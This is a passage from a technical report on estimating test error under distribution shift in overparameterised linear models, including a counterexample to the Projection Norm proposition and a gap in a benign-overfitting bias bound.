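Earlier work had shown that a model can generalise from training to test data if the two have similar inputs and some single classifier is accurate on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift, whatever the learning algorithm.

The proof uses two labelings that fit the same data. In one construction, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a small number, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no input occurs in both distributions. Any classifier's target errors under the two labelings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The vectors θₜ above play the same role as these labelings.

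The two-block example with σ > 0 does not satisfy the similarity assumption. The classifiers sign(x₁ + tx₁₅₀₀) and sign(x₁ − tx₁₅₀₀) agree on every source input but disagree on target inputs whenever |x₁| < t|x₁₅₀₀|, which is almost always the case when t is large. The distance therefore has its maximum value for any positive σ.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data, where this reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. In the overparameterised linear model, reweighting does not change the solution, because with any positive weights, gradient descent from zero stays in the training span and ends at the exact fit θ̂.

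Another remedy is to transform the inputs until source and target look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this transformation cannot create labels where the source has no information. In the two-block example, deleting the last 500 coordinates makes the two input distributions identical but does not change the predictions or their errors.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating the error of a given classifier is in general no easier than learning a better one. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the target's label probabilities p(y|x) are. If two versions of p(y|x) are possible, a classifier that always picks a class to which the second version gives more probability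 than the first does has a higher error under the first, and the available data do not show which version is true. The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, so a particular classifier may have the same accuracy under both versions.

Garg and colleagues also describe two cases in which the accuracy is identifiable. Under covariate shift, if every target input could also occur in the source, we can weight labelled source examples by the ratio of target to source density. Under label shift, we can weight them by the ratio of class frequencies. But the two corrections can give different estimates from the same data. In the paper's example, each class is a Gaussian cluster whose proportion changes between source and target. The unlabelled inputs are consistent with either kind of shift, so a method that assumes the wrong one gives the wrong error.

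Even overlap between the training and target distributions may not be enough when data are limited. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, under covariate shift, the number of examples needed can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. The version of the theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers cases where the distance between the input distributions is zero and some classifier in the class makes no errors on the target. In some settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect.

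Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace these conditions with an assumption about simple classifiers. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as their rate of disagreement on target inputs minus their rate on source inputs. A classifier's target error equals its source error plus its discrepancy with the true labeling. Since the true labeling is unknown, they train a second classifier, the critic, to make the discrepancy as large as possible. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labeling. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

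target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples, and the source error and the discrepancy are measured on those examples. With 5,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.05.

The bound held in almost all of the reported experiments, where the critics were linear functions of a network's learned features or of its logits. The two-block classification example shows why the choice of critic matters. (The numbers here are the author's own and ignore sampling error.) The model's output has the same distribution on source and target inputs, so a critic that uses only this output has zero discrepancy, and the bound stays at 34% while the true error rises towards 50%. For any positive σ, a linear critic that uses the raw inputs can agree with the model on all source inputs and disagree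 on almost half of the target inputs. The resulting bound of about 84% is valid but far too high when σ is small.

| Source | Added assumption | What it makes possible | Does it hold in the two-block example with σ > 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | similar inputs and a jointly accurate classifier | learning to predict target labels | no, the distance is at its maximum |
| Garg and colleagues | covariate shift, with every target input possible in the source | estimating accuracy by weighting inputs | no, the last 500 coordinates are always zero in the source |
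| Garg and colleagues | label shift | estimating accuracy by weighting classes | no, the inputs within each class change |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | a simple critic has at least the discrepancy of the true labeling | an upper bound on the error | not for critics that use only the output; yes for linear critics on raw inputs |

### Disagreement between randomly initialised models

The models in this section have so far started at zero. If gradient descent starts at θ₀ instead, it keeps the component of θ₀ outside the span of the training inputs and ends at Pθ* + (I − P)θ₀. The output at a test input x then includes an extra term, the dot product of (I − P)x and θ₀.

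Suppose we train two models on the same data from independent Gaussian starts θ₀ and θ₀′. Their outputs at x differ by

((I − P)x)·(θ₀ − θ₀′).

The two models' outputs at x differ with probability one if x has any component outside the training span, and are equal otherwise. A user can therefore detect such inputs by comparing the outputs, without computing P.

If each entry of θ₀ has variance α², the variance of the output across models is α²‖(I − P)x‖². Young checked this formula with 60 parameters and 20 training examples. The variance in ensembles of 256 models matched it with a median relative error of 1.9%, across initialisation scales that differed by a factor of about 300. In the two-block example, the variance averages α²(500 + 500σ²) over the test inputs, so disagreement increases with σ.

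The formula is the posterior variance from the previous section with α in place of τ. If α = τ, each trained model is a random draw from the posterior. Otherwise, the disagreement differs from the posterior variance by a factor of (α/τ)². Whoever trains the models chooses α, and this choice contains no information about the ground truth. Disagreement is the same whether θ* is e₁ or e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, although only the second makes the loss grow with σ.

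Random starts also increase a single model's expected test loss by α² times the mean squared off-span length of the test inputs. With α² = 0.001 and σ = 2, the expected loss in the two-block example rises from 4.5 to 7. Averaging the outputs of K models divides the added error by K.

The outputs of a single randomly initialised model also depend on off-span inputs, so the claim that they cannot do so requires a zero start. But this dependence does not make confidence a better guide. With α² = 0.001, the variance of the outputs is about 1 + 0.5σ², which triples between σ = 0 and σ = 2. Larger outputs mean higher confidence, so average confidence would rise along with the error. (The calculations of the added error and of this variance are the author's own.)

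Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, can remove the disagreement. The training data do not affect the off-span component of θ₀, so weight decay shrinks it to zero with enough steps. All the models then converge to the same solution and agree even on inputs where their predictions are wrong.

Young proves a related result for any training procedure that converges to a unique best predictor. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small neural networks, a standard measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true uncertainty it is meant to estimate stayed at 0.368.

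Disagreement between neural networks often tracks their error better than this theory suggests. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of networks on original and shifted data. On six of the eight shifts in its main comparison, accuracy on the shifted data was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original data, after a standard rescaling. Agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. On foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy and agreement lines matched for neural networks but not for linear models, random forests or the other model types tested. The linear theory explains why disagreement can reveal new input directions, but not why it should match the size of the error.

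## The Projection Norm bound: statement, proof and a gap

The training data and the test inputs do not determine the test loss, so any method that estimates it must assume something about the ground truth. Yu and colleagues make an assumption about its length. They propose the Projection Norm and prove that, in the linear model, it bounds the test loss from above and below. However, the proof needs a stronger assumption about the directions of the inputs than the one they write in symbols.

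### Retraining on the model's own predictions

In the linear model, the method has three steps:

1. Use the trained model θ̂ to predict the responses to the test inputs. These predictions, X̃θ̂, serve as "pseudo-labels".
2. Train a new model on the test inputs by gradient descent from zero, as if the pseudo-labels were the true responses.
3. Measure the distance between the new parameter vector and θ̂.

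Gradient descent from zero on inputs X with responses Xθ* ends at Pθ*. In step 2 the inputs are X̃ and the responses are X̃θ̂, so it ends at P̃θ̂. The distance in step 3 is the linear Projection Norm,

‖θ̂ − P̃θ̂‖.

The old and new models give identical outputs on every test input, because X̃P̃ = X̃. They differ only in their parameters. By Pythagoras' theorem, and with the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator applied to the test inputs,

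‖θ̂ − P̃θ̂‖² = ‖θ̂‖² − ‖P̃θ̂‖² = ‖θ̂‖² − (X̃θ̂)ᵀ(X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹(X̃θ̂).

The last expression shows that the linear Projection Norm depends on the dot products among the test inputs and the length of θ̂, as well as on the outputs X̃θ̂. The training inputs affect it only through θ̂.

In the three-dimensional example, the training inputs were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the fit was θ̂ = (2, 1, −1), with squared length 6. If the ground truth is (3, 0, 0), three possible test sets give these values:

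| Test inputs | Retrained model P̃θ̂ | Squared linear Projection Norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1) | (1/2, 1, 1/2) | 4.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | 0 | 1/3 |

The linear Projection Norm is largest for the test set without errors and zero for a test set with an error. This can happen because the norm and the loss depend on different parts of θ*. Since θ̂ = Pθ*, the norm is the length of (I − P̃)Pθ*, the part of θ̂ orthogonal to the span of the test inputs. The loss depends on P̃(I − P)θ*, which comes from test directions that are missing from the training inputs.

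In their slides, Yu and colleagues say that ‖(I − P̃)Pθ*‖ "intuitively" measures the part of θ* that causes the loss. Their formal result needs assumptions that connect this norm to the loss.

### The assumptions and the proposition

The matrix X̃ᵀX̃ has m non-zero eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₘ if the test inputs are linearly independent. The corresponding eigenvectors v₁, …, vₘ form an orthonormal basis of the test span. Each eigenvalue λⱼ equals ‖X̃vⱼ‖², the sum of the squared components of the test inputs along vⱼ. Likewise, the eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of XᵀX, ordered by decreasing eigenvalue, form an orthonormal basis of the training span.

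Yu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Assumption 4.1, covariate shift.** This is the noiseless setting used so far, with one θ* behind both the training and the test responses.
- **Assumption 4.2, equal norms.** The ground truth has equally long projections onto the two spans: ‖Pθ*‖ = ‖P̃θ*‖.
- **Assumption 4.3, spectral properties.** For some k between 0 and the smaller of m and n, the k major directions of the two datasets span the same subspace, and the subspaces of the remaining, minor directions have only the zero vector in common:

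span{u₁, …, uₖ} = span{v₁, …, vₖ},

span{uₖ₊₁, …, uₙ} ∩ span{vₖ₊₁, …, vₘ} = {0}.

Proposition 4.4 states that, under these assumptions,

λₘ/m ≤ TestLoss / ‖θ̂ − P̃θ̂‖² ≤ λₖ₊₁/m.

The paper defines the λⱼ inconsistently. In Assumption 4.3 it writes the test covariance as (1/m) Σⱼ λⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ, which makes the λⱼ eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃. The text of the proposition instead calls them eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃/m. That reading divides by m twice and makes both bounds too small by a factor of m. The λⱼ here are always eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃, before division by m. (The λ in the earlier largest-angle bound already included that division.)

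The upper bound contains λₖ₊₁ rather than the largest eigenvalue λ₁. This avoids one weakness of the largest-angle bound, which becomes very loose when the test inputs are large in directions that the training data cover. Under Assumption 4.3, the training data cover all the major test directions, so the model makes no error along them.

The two bounds can still be far apart. For example, if λⱼ is proportional to 1/j, with k = 200 and m = 5,000, the upper bound is about 25 times the lower one.

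### The proof

Let P₀ be the projection onto the shared major directions. The projections onto the minor directions are Q = P − P₀ for the training inputs and Q̃ = P̃ − P₀ for the test inputs. Major and minor directions are orthogonal within each dataset, so P₀Q = 0 and Q̃P₀ = 0. In this notation, the proof by Yu and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The exact formula for the loss is (1/m)‖X̃(I − P)θ*‖². Since X̃ = X̃P̃, this equals (1/m)‖X̃P̃(I − P)θ*‖².

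2. Expanding the product of projections gives

   P̃(I − P) = (P₀ + Q̃)(I − P₀ − Q) = Q̃ − Q̃Q.

   The paper gives the result as Q̃ alone, which requires Q̃Q = 0.

3. With that simplification, the loss is a weighted sum over the minor test directions:

   TestLoss = (1/m)‖X̃Q̃θ*‖² = (1/m) Σⱼ₌ₖ₊₁ᵐ λⱼ(vⱼ·θ*)².

   Replacing every λⱼ in the sum by the smallest one, λₘ, or the largest one, λₖ₊₁, gives

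   (λₘ/m)‖Q̃θ*‖² ≤ TestLoss ≤ (λₖ₊₁/m)‖Q̃θ*‖².

4. Both Pθ* and P̃θ* contain the major component P₀θ*. Subtracting its squared length from both sides of ‖Pθ*‖² = ‖P̃θ*‖² leaves ‖Qθ*‖² = ‖Q̃θ*‖².

5. It remains to show that ‖Qθ*‖ is the linear Projection Norm. By Pythagoras, ‖Qθ*‖² = ‖Pθ*‖² − ‖P₀θ*‖². The paper replaces P₀θ* by P̃Pθ*. But P̃P = P₀ + Q̃Q, so this step also requires Q̃Q = 0. Since Pθ* = θ̂, the result is then ‖θ̂‖² − ‖P̃θ̂‖², the squared linear Projection Norm.

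The product Q̃Q is zero exactly when every minor training direction is orthogonal to every minor test direction. Yu and colleagues describe Assumption 4.3 this way, writing that "the small eigenvectors are orthogonal", but their formula requires only that the two subspaces intersect at zero. Any two different lines through the origin satisfy that requirement, even if they are not orthogonal.

The proof is correct if we replace the formula with the orthogonality condition uᵢ·vⱼ = 0 for all i, j > k. The bounds are then the best possible, because the loss equals the lower bound when Q̃θ* lies along vₘ and the upper bound when Q̃θ* lies along vₖ₊₁.

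### A counterexample to the stated version

The following example satisfies all three assumptions as written but violates the proposition. (The example and the corrected bound below are the author's own.)

```
training inputs:  (3, 0, 0)   (0, 1, 0)
test inputs:      (3, 0, 0)   (0, 1, √3)
```

The training span is span{e₁, e₂} and the test span is span{e₁, v}, where v = (0, ½, √3/2). The nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX are 9 and 1, and those of X̃ᵀX̃ are 9 and 4. With k = 1, the shared major direction is e₁, and the minor directions are e₂ for training and v for test. The angle between e₂ and v is 60°, so the lines through them meet only at zero.

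The ground truth could be (a, 1, 1/√3) or (a, 1, −√3), for any number a. Both have ‖Pθ*‖² = a² + 1. The dot product with v is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so ‖P̃θ*‖² is also a² + 1 for both, and the equal-norm assumption holds.

Both ground truths produce the same training responses and therefore the same fit, θ̂ = (a, 1, 0). Retraining gives P̃θ̂ = (a, 1/4, √3/4), so the squared linear Projection Norm is 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4. The model is correct on the test input (3, 0, 0), and its whole error comes from (0, 1, √3):

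| | θ* = (a, 1, 1/√3) | θ* = (a, 1, −√3) |
|---|---|---|
| True response to (0, 1, √3) | 2 | −2 |
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Test loss | 1/2 | 9/2 |
| Loss divided by squared linear Projection Norm | 2/3 | 6 |
| The same ratio in terms of λ₂ and m | λ₂/(3m) | 3λ₂/m |

Since k + 1 = m = 2, the proposition's lower and upper bounds coincide, so the ratio would have to be exactly λ₂/m = 2 and the loss 1.5. The actual loss is 0.5 for one ground truth and 4.5 for the other. Rescaling the second test input changes λ₂ and the loss together, so the actual loss still differs from the required one by factors of 1/3 and 3.

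### A corrected bound

The size of the discrepancy depends on c, the cosine of the smallest angle between the minor training and test subspaces. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) states that, for two subspaces that meet only at zero, this cosine equals the norm of the product of their projections. Here, ‖Q̃Q‖ = c < 1.

Let s be the length of both Qθ* and Q̃θ*, which step 4 of the proof shows to be equal without using orthogonality. Let hs be the length of Q̃Qθ*, so that h is at most c. Keeping the Q̃Q terms in steps 2 and 5 has two effects:

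- The vector that determines the loss becomes Q̃θ* − Q̃Qθ*. Its length is between (1 − h)s and (1 + h)s.
- The squared linear Projection Norm becomes (1 − h²)s².

Dividing the squared lengths gives factors of (1 − h)/(1 + h) and (1 + h)/(1 − h), which are furthest from 1 when h = c. The stated assumptions therefore imply

((1 − c)/(1 + c)) · λₘ/m ≤ TestLoss / ‖θ̂ − P̃θ̂‖² ≤ ((1 + c)/(1 − c)) · λₖ₊₁/m.

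With c = 0, this is the original proposition. With c = ½, the extra factors are 1/3 and 3, and the two ground truths in the counterexample reach them. With c = 0.9, the upper bound is 19 times the original one, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1.

Random subspaces give an idea of typical values of c in high dimensions. If each minor subspace is random and has a tenth of the available dimensions, the smallest angle between them is about 53°, so c is about 0.6 and the upper bound is four times the original. If each has a hundredth of the dimensions, c is about 0.2 and the upper bound is only 1.5 times the original. Yu and colleagues checked their assumptions on image features with about this second proportion, 5,000 inputs in 500,000 dimensions. The gap in the proof would therefore matter little for those features if their minor directions behaved like random ones, but directions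 derived from real images may be more closely aligned.

### What the equal-norm assumption supplies

The equal-norm assumption is essential even if the minor directions are orthogonal. Suppose the training span is span{e₁, e₂}, the test span is span{e₁, e₃}, and θ* = (1, 1, b). The fit is (1, 1, 0) and the linear Projection Norm is 1 for every b, but the loss is λ₂b²/m, which can be any non-negative number. The equal-norm assumption requires 1 + b² = 1 + 1, so b is 1 or −1 and the loss is λ₂/m.

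The training data don't determine b. The assumption makes the weight of θ* on e₃, the new test direction, equal in size to its weight on e₂, the training direction that the test inputs lack. The training data determine the weight on e₂, so the linear Projection Norm can measure it. Inferring the loss from that measurement depends entirely on the assumption.

The non-identifiability proof in the previous section used ground truths θ̂ + tr that all fit the same data, where r was the off-span component of a test input. Along this line, ‖P(θ̂ + tr)‖ always equals ‖θ̂‖, while ‖P̃(θ̂ + tr)‖² is quadratic in t. The equal-norm assumption can therefore hold for at most two values of t, which narrows the possible losses along the line from every non-negative number to at most two. In the 60° counterexample, the two solutions have different losses.

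Users cannot check the assumption without test labels, because P̃θ* is the shortest exact fit to the true test responses. With those labels, they could measure the loss directly. They can still check the assumption on other test sets that have labels, as Yu and colleagues did with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and hope that it also holds for similar shifts.

The number of test inputs also affects whether the assumption is plausible. Hastie and colleagues show that the span of n random Gaussian inputs captures, on average, a share n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. If the m test inputs are random in the same way, their span captures a share m/d. Pθ* and P̃θ* then have about the same length when m = n, but P̃θ* is about twice as long when m = 4n. More generally, adding a test input can lengthen P̃θ* but never shorten it, so the assumption usually cannot hold for both a test set and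 a larger one that contains it.

The assumption fails for all three test sets in the three-dimensional example. The squared length of Pθ* is 6, while the squared length of P̃θ* is 9, 1.5 and 9 for the three sets. Neither the original proposition nor the corrected bound applies to these sets, which is why the linear Projection Norm can rank them so badly.

The equal-norm assumption fixes the total squared weight over the test span, while the earlier average-case estimate fixes the average squared weight per direction. The earlier estimate can therefore vary with the number of new directions in the test inputs.

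### The response to a growing shift

In the two-block example, the 500 training inputs vary only in the first 1,000 coordinates, and the 500 test inputs also vary in another 500 coordinates, where their standard deviation is σ. We can use a formula for random projections to calculate how the linear Projection Norm changes with σ.

Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, studied the span of m random inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the average of I − P̃ is close to (γΣ + I)⁻¹, where γ is the positive number that gives this matrix a trace of d − m. Here Σ has 1,000 diagonal entries equal to 1 and 500 equal to σ², so the condition on γ is

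1000/(1 + γ) + 500/(1 + γσ²) = 1000,

which simplifies to 2σ²γ² + γ = 1. The fit θ̂ lies in the first 1,000 coordinates and is independent of the test inputs. The average squared linear Projection Norm is therefore about ‖θ̂‖²/(1 + γ). (The calculations for this example are the author's own.)

At σ = 0, γ is 1. The 500 test inputs span half of the 1,000 dimensions and capture half of the squared length of θ̂, so the linear Projection Norm is √½‖θ̂‖, or about 0.71‖θ̂‖. As σ grows, the test span tilts towards the new coordinates and captures less of θ̂. The new block's 500 dimensions can contain the whole test span in the limit, so the linear Projection Norm approaches ‖θ̂‖.

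The table compares it with the regression loss and the classification error for the earlier ground truth, e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, and for e₁, which has no weight in the new block.

| σ | Linear Projection Norm divided by ‖θ̂‖ | Loss, θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀ | Error rate, θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀ | Loss, θ* = e₁ | Error rate, θ* = e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 34% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 36% | 0.5 | 34% |
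| 1 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 39% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 4.5 | 43% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 25.5 | 47% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 100.5 | 48% | 0.5 | 34% |

Dereziński and colleagues require the trace of Σ divided by Σ's largest eigenvalue to exceed the number of inputs, 500. At σ = 10 this ratio is only 510, so the approximation is less certain there. The limit does not depend on the approximation.

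With θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, the linear Projection Norm rises with the loss but cannot exceed ‖θ̂‖. Between σ = 0 and σ = 10, its square less than doubles while the loss grows about 200-fold. The loss depends on how large the test inputs are in the new directions, but the projection P̃ depends only on their span. In Proposition 4.4, the eigenvalues λⱼ account for the size of the inputs. The proposition does not cover this example, because the random training and test spans share no major directions, but its form shows why the linear Projection Norm alone is not enough to estimate a squared loss.

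The classification error that Yu and colleagues plotted levels off as σ grows, as the linear Projection Norm does, so the two match much more closely.

If the ground truth is e₁, the linear Projection Norm rises by the same amount, but neither the loss nor the error rate changes, so the rise is a false alarm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method for neural networks has a related weakness because it responds to every difference between two distributions, including those that make the task easier. Under label shift, it typically overestimated the error.

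The opposite failure occurs with 1,500 or more test inputs. For any positive σ, they span all 1,500 dimensions, so P̃ is the identity matrix and the linear Projection Norm is zero, although the expected loss is still 0.5 + σ² if θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀. Comparing shifts by their linear Projection Norm therefore requires test sets of the same size, with fewer inputs than the model has parameters.

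## Finite-sample bounds when the labels are noisy

The formulas so far assume exact labels. Suppose instead that the training responses are y = Xθ* + ε, where the entries of ε are independent with mean zero and variance v². The minimum-norm interpolator is then

θ̂ = Pθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

### Bias and variance

From here on, Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and Σ̃ that of the test inputs. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk on the test distribution is the sum of a bias B and a variance V:

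B = θ*ᵀ(I − P)Σ̃(I − P)θ*,

V = v² tr(Σ̃Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X).

The bias is the noiseless test loss, with the test distribution in place of a finite test set, so it depends on θ* only through its off-span component. The variance comes from the noise term of θ̂. In the three-dimensional example with θ* = (3, 0, 0), the two parts are:

| Test input | Position | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | inside the training span | 0 | 2v² |
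| (1, 0, 0) | partly outside | 1 | 5v²/9 |
| (1, −1, 1) | orthogonal to the training span | 9 | 0 |

Label noise causes no error on the last input, because the fit has no component in that input's direction. More noise makes predictions worse in directions the training data covers, but doesn't change the error from directions the data is missing.

### Benign overfitting and effective rank

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when an exact fit to noisy labels does little harm on new data from the training distribution. Their answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Σ, which are the variances of the training inputs along its eigenvectors. Two "effective ranks" describe the directions after the first k:

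r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁,

R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ².

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3, however many directions there are.

A rough calculation, simplified for this report, shows why a large effective rank protects against noise. Suppose there are only minor directions, with total variance s and effective rank much larger than n.

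1. Any two training inputs are then nearly orthogonal and each has squared length close to s, so XXᵀ is close to sI.
2. The noise part of θ̂ is therefore about Xᵀε/s. Its i-th entry has variance nλᵢv²/s².
3. An error in the i-th parameter adds to the risk in proportion to λᵢ. The total is v²n Σλᵢ²/s², which is v²n/R₀.

The noise is spread over so many parameters that little of it affects any one prediction.

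If there are also k major directions, the minor ones act on them like the penalty in ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a constant times ‖θ‖². The constant here is s, the total variance of the minor directions. The major directions then add a variance of about v²k/n, as in ordinary regression with k parameters.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that these two terms are right up to constant factors. They choose k as the smallest number for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. If this k is itself a sizeable fraction of n, or no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance. Otherwise the variance is of order

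v²(k/n + n/R_k).

Overfitting is benign if k/n, n/R_k and r₀/n all go to zero as n grows. The last condition keeps the bias small, but it is hard to meet together with the others because it limits the total variance of the minor directions. For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, very few spectra satisfy all three. Among variances of the form 1/(j^a (ln(j + 1))^b), only those with a = 1 and b > 1 do. Many more spectra satisfy them if the number of dimensions grows faster than n, such as exponentially decaying variances with a small, equal variance added in every dimension.

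Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, sharpened the treatment of the bias. For test inputs from the training distribution, their bound is, up to a constant,

B_ID = (s/n)² Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤k₎ θ*ᵢ²/λᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢθ*ᵢ².

Without an explicit ridge penalty, both terms come from the component of θ* outside the training span. The first term arises because the span is tilted slightly away from the major directions, so it misses a small part of each. The second term is the signal in the minor directions, nearly all of which lies outside the span. With 60 examples, 10 major directions and 1,200 equal minor ones, the span captures about 50/1,200, or 4%, of the squared length of a minor direction.

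The matching lower bound averages over ground truths whose coordinates have random signs. For a particular θ*, errors from different coordinates can cancel, but averaging over the signs removes this effect.

### Shifts that rescale fixed directions

Mallinar and colleagues extended these results to covariate shift, under the assumption that Σ and Σ̃ commute. The two matrices then have the same eigenvectors, so a shift can change the variance along each direction from λᵢ to λ̃ᵢ but cannot rotate the directions. If r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n, the variance is, up to constants,

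V ≈ v² [ (1/n) Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤k₎ λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ + n Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λ̃ᵢλᵢ / s² ].

The shift multiplies direction i's contribution by λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ. In the simplified calculation above, this means replacing λᵢ with λ̃ᵢ in the third step.

Their lower bound on the bias, again averaged over random signs, is of order

Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤k₎ λ̃ᵢθ*ᵢ² / (1 + nλᵢ/s)² + Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λ̃ᵢθ*ᵢ².

The upper bound is less precise. It is of order ‖θ*‖² Σᵢ λ̃ᵢ/(1 + nλᵢ/s), which multiplies the term for each direction by the whole squared length of θ*, even if θ* has no component in that direction. If θ* has weight in only one of a thousand equal minor directions, those directions contribute a thousand times as much to this bound as to the lower bound.

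For a simpler picture, suppose the shift multiplies every major variance by α and every minor variance by β. The variance then changes from about v²(k/n + n/R_k) to about

v²(α(k/n) + β(n/R_k)).

If α and β lie on opposite sides of 1, the effect of the shift depends on how overparameterised the model is. Mallinar and colleagues call overparameterisation mild if the minor directions dominate that effect and severe if the major ones do.

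The table uses 60 examples and 10 major directions. All minor directions have equal variance, so R_k is d − 10. Shift A doubles the major variances and divides the minor ones by ten, as in a simulation by Mallinar and colleagues. Shift B halves the major variances and doubles the minor ones. (The values are the author's own, in units of v² and with all unknown constants set to 1.)

| Dimensions d | k/n | n/R_k | Variance without shift | Under shift A | Under shift B |
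|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (mild) | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 1,210 (severe) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Shift A is helpful at 110 dimensions and harmful at 1,210, and shift B has the opposite effects. By this approximation, shift A changes from helpful to harmful at 334 dimensions. In the simulation, averaged over 100 runs, Mallinar and colleagues also saw the effect reverse as the number of dimensions increased beyond n.

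Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation makes the model more robust to shifts in the minor directions, because the variance still goes to zero if β grows more slowly than R_k/n. This robustness applies only to the noise term. With n = 60 and R_k = 1,000,000, multiplying the minor variances by 1,000 raises their noise term only to 0.06v², but it also multiplies the bias term Σλ̃ᵢθ*ᵢ² by 1,000, and no amount of overparameterisation reduces that factor. They base their classification of shifts on the variance because the bias was negligible in their benign experiments. The bias may not be negligible when the test inputs vary much more in the minor directions and the ground truth has weight in them.

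### Any test covariance

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the assumption that the covariances commute. They split both matrices into a block for the k major training directions and a block for the minor ones, written with subscripts k and −k. The matrix

T = Σₖ^(−1/2) Σ̃ₖ Σₖ^(−1/2)

measures the shift in the major directions and is the identity if nothing changes there. Their Theorem 2 covers ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation. It requires n to be smaller than r_k but larger than a polynomial in k and some ratios of eigenvalues. With high probability, and up to constants,

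V ≤ v² [ tr(T)/n + (n/R_k) · tr(Σ₋ₖΣ̃₋ₖ)/tr(Σ₋ₖ²) ],

B ≤ B_ID · ( ‖T‖ + (n/r_k) · ‖Σ̃₋ₖ‖/‖Σ₋ₖ‖ ).

If there is an explicit ridge penalty, s in B_ID and in the effective ranks includes it. If there is no shift, the theorem reduces to Tsigler and Bartlett's result. If the covariances commute, the theorem's variance bound has the same minor term as Mallinar and colleagues' variance bound.

Tang and colleagues emphasise that the training inputs need many minor directions of similar variance, but that for the test inputs only the total variance in those directions matters. This is because training spreads the noise almost evenly over the minor parameters. If 1,200 minor directions each have training variance λ, the noise term depends only on the sum of the test variances in those directions. It is the same whether the test inputs have variance λ in all 1,200 directions or variance 1,200λ in one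 direction and none in the others.

The bias bound is more sensitive to how the test variance is distributed, because it measures the overall size of Σ̃₋ₖ by its largest eigenvalue, whereas the other bound uses the sum of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is 1,200 times larger in the second case.

To check the theorem, Tang and colleagues simulated minimum-norm interpolation with 10 major directions of variance 1 and n² minor ones of variance n^(−1.5). They increased either ‖T‖ or the trace ratio in the variance bound to 5, 25 and 100 while keeping the other at 1. The excess risk rose with the size of the shift but fell roughly as 1/n in every case, with a slope near −1 on a log-log plot.

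### A gap in the bias bound

As printed, the bias bound fails when the ground truth has weight in the minor directions. The counterexample and the repair are the author's own. Let θ* lie entirely in one minor direction, where the training inputs have variance 0 and the test inputs have variance 1. The noiseless training responses are all zero, so the model's average prediction is zero and the bias is ‖θ*‖². But B_ID weights the minor signal by the training variance, so both B_ID and the bound are zero.

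The same problem arises when the training variance in that direction is tiny but positive, because the bias is still close to ‖θ*‖² while the bound shrinks with the variance.

The factor n/r_k makes sense for signal in the major directions. Fitting that signal also puts small weights on the minor parameters, and the factor limits the resulting error. It doesn't limit the error from minor signal that the fit misses altogether. A safe repair is to apply the theorem only to the major part of θ* and account for the minor part separately:

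B ≤ 2B_major + 2‖Σ̃‖ ‖θ*₋ₖ‖².

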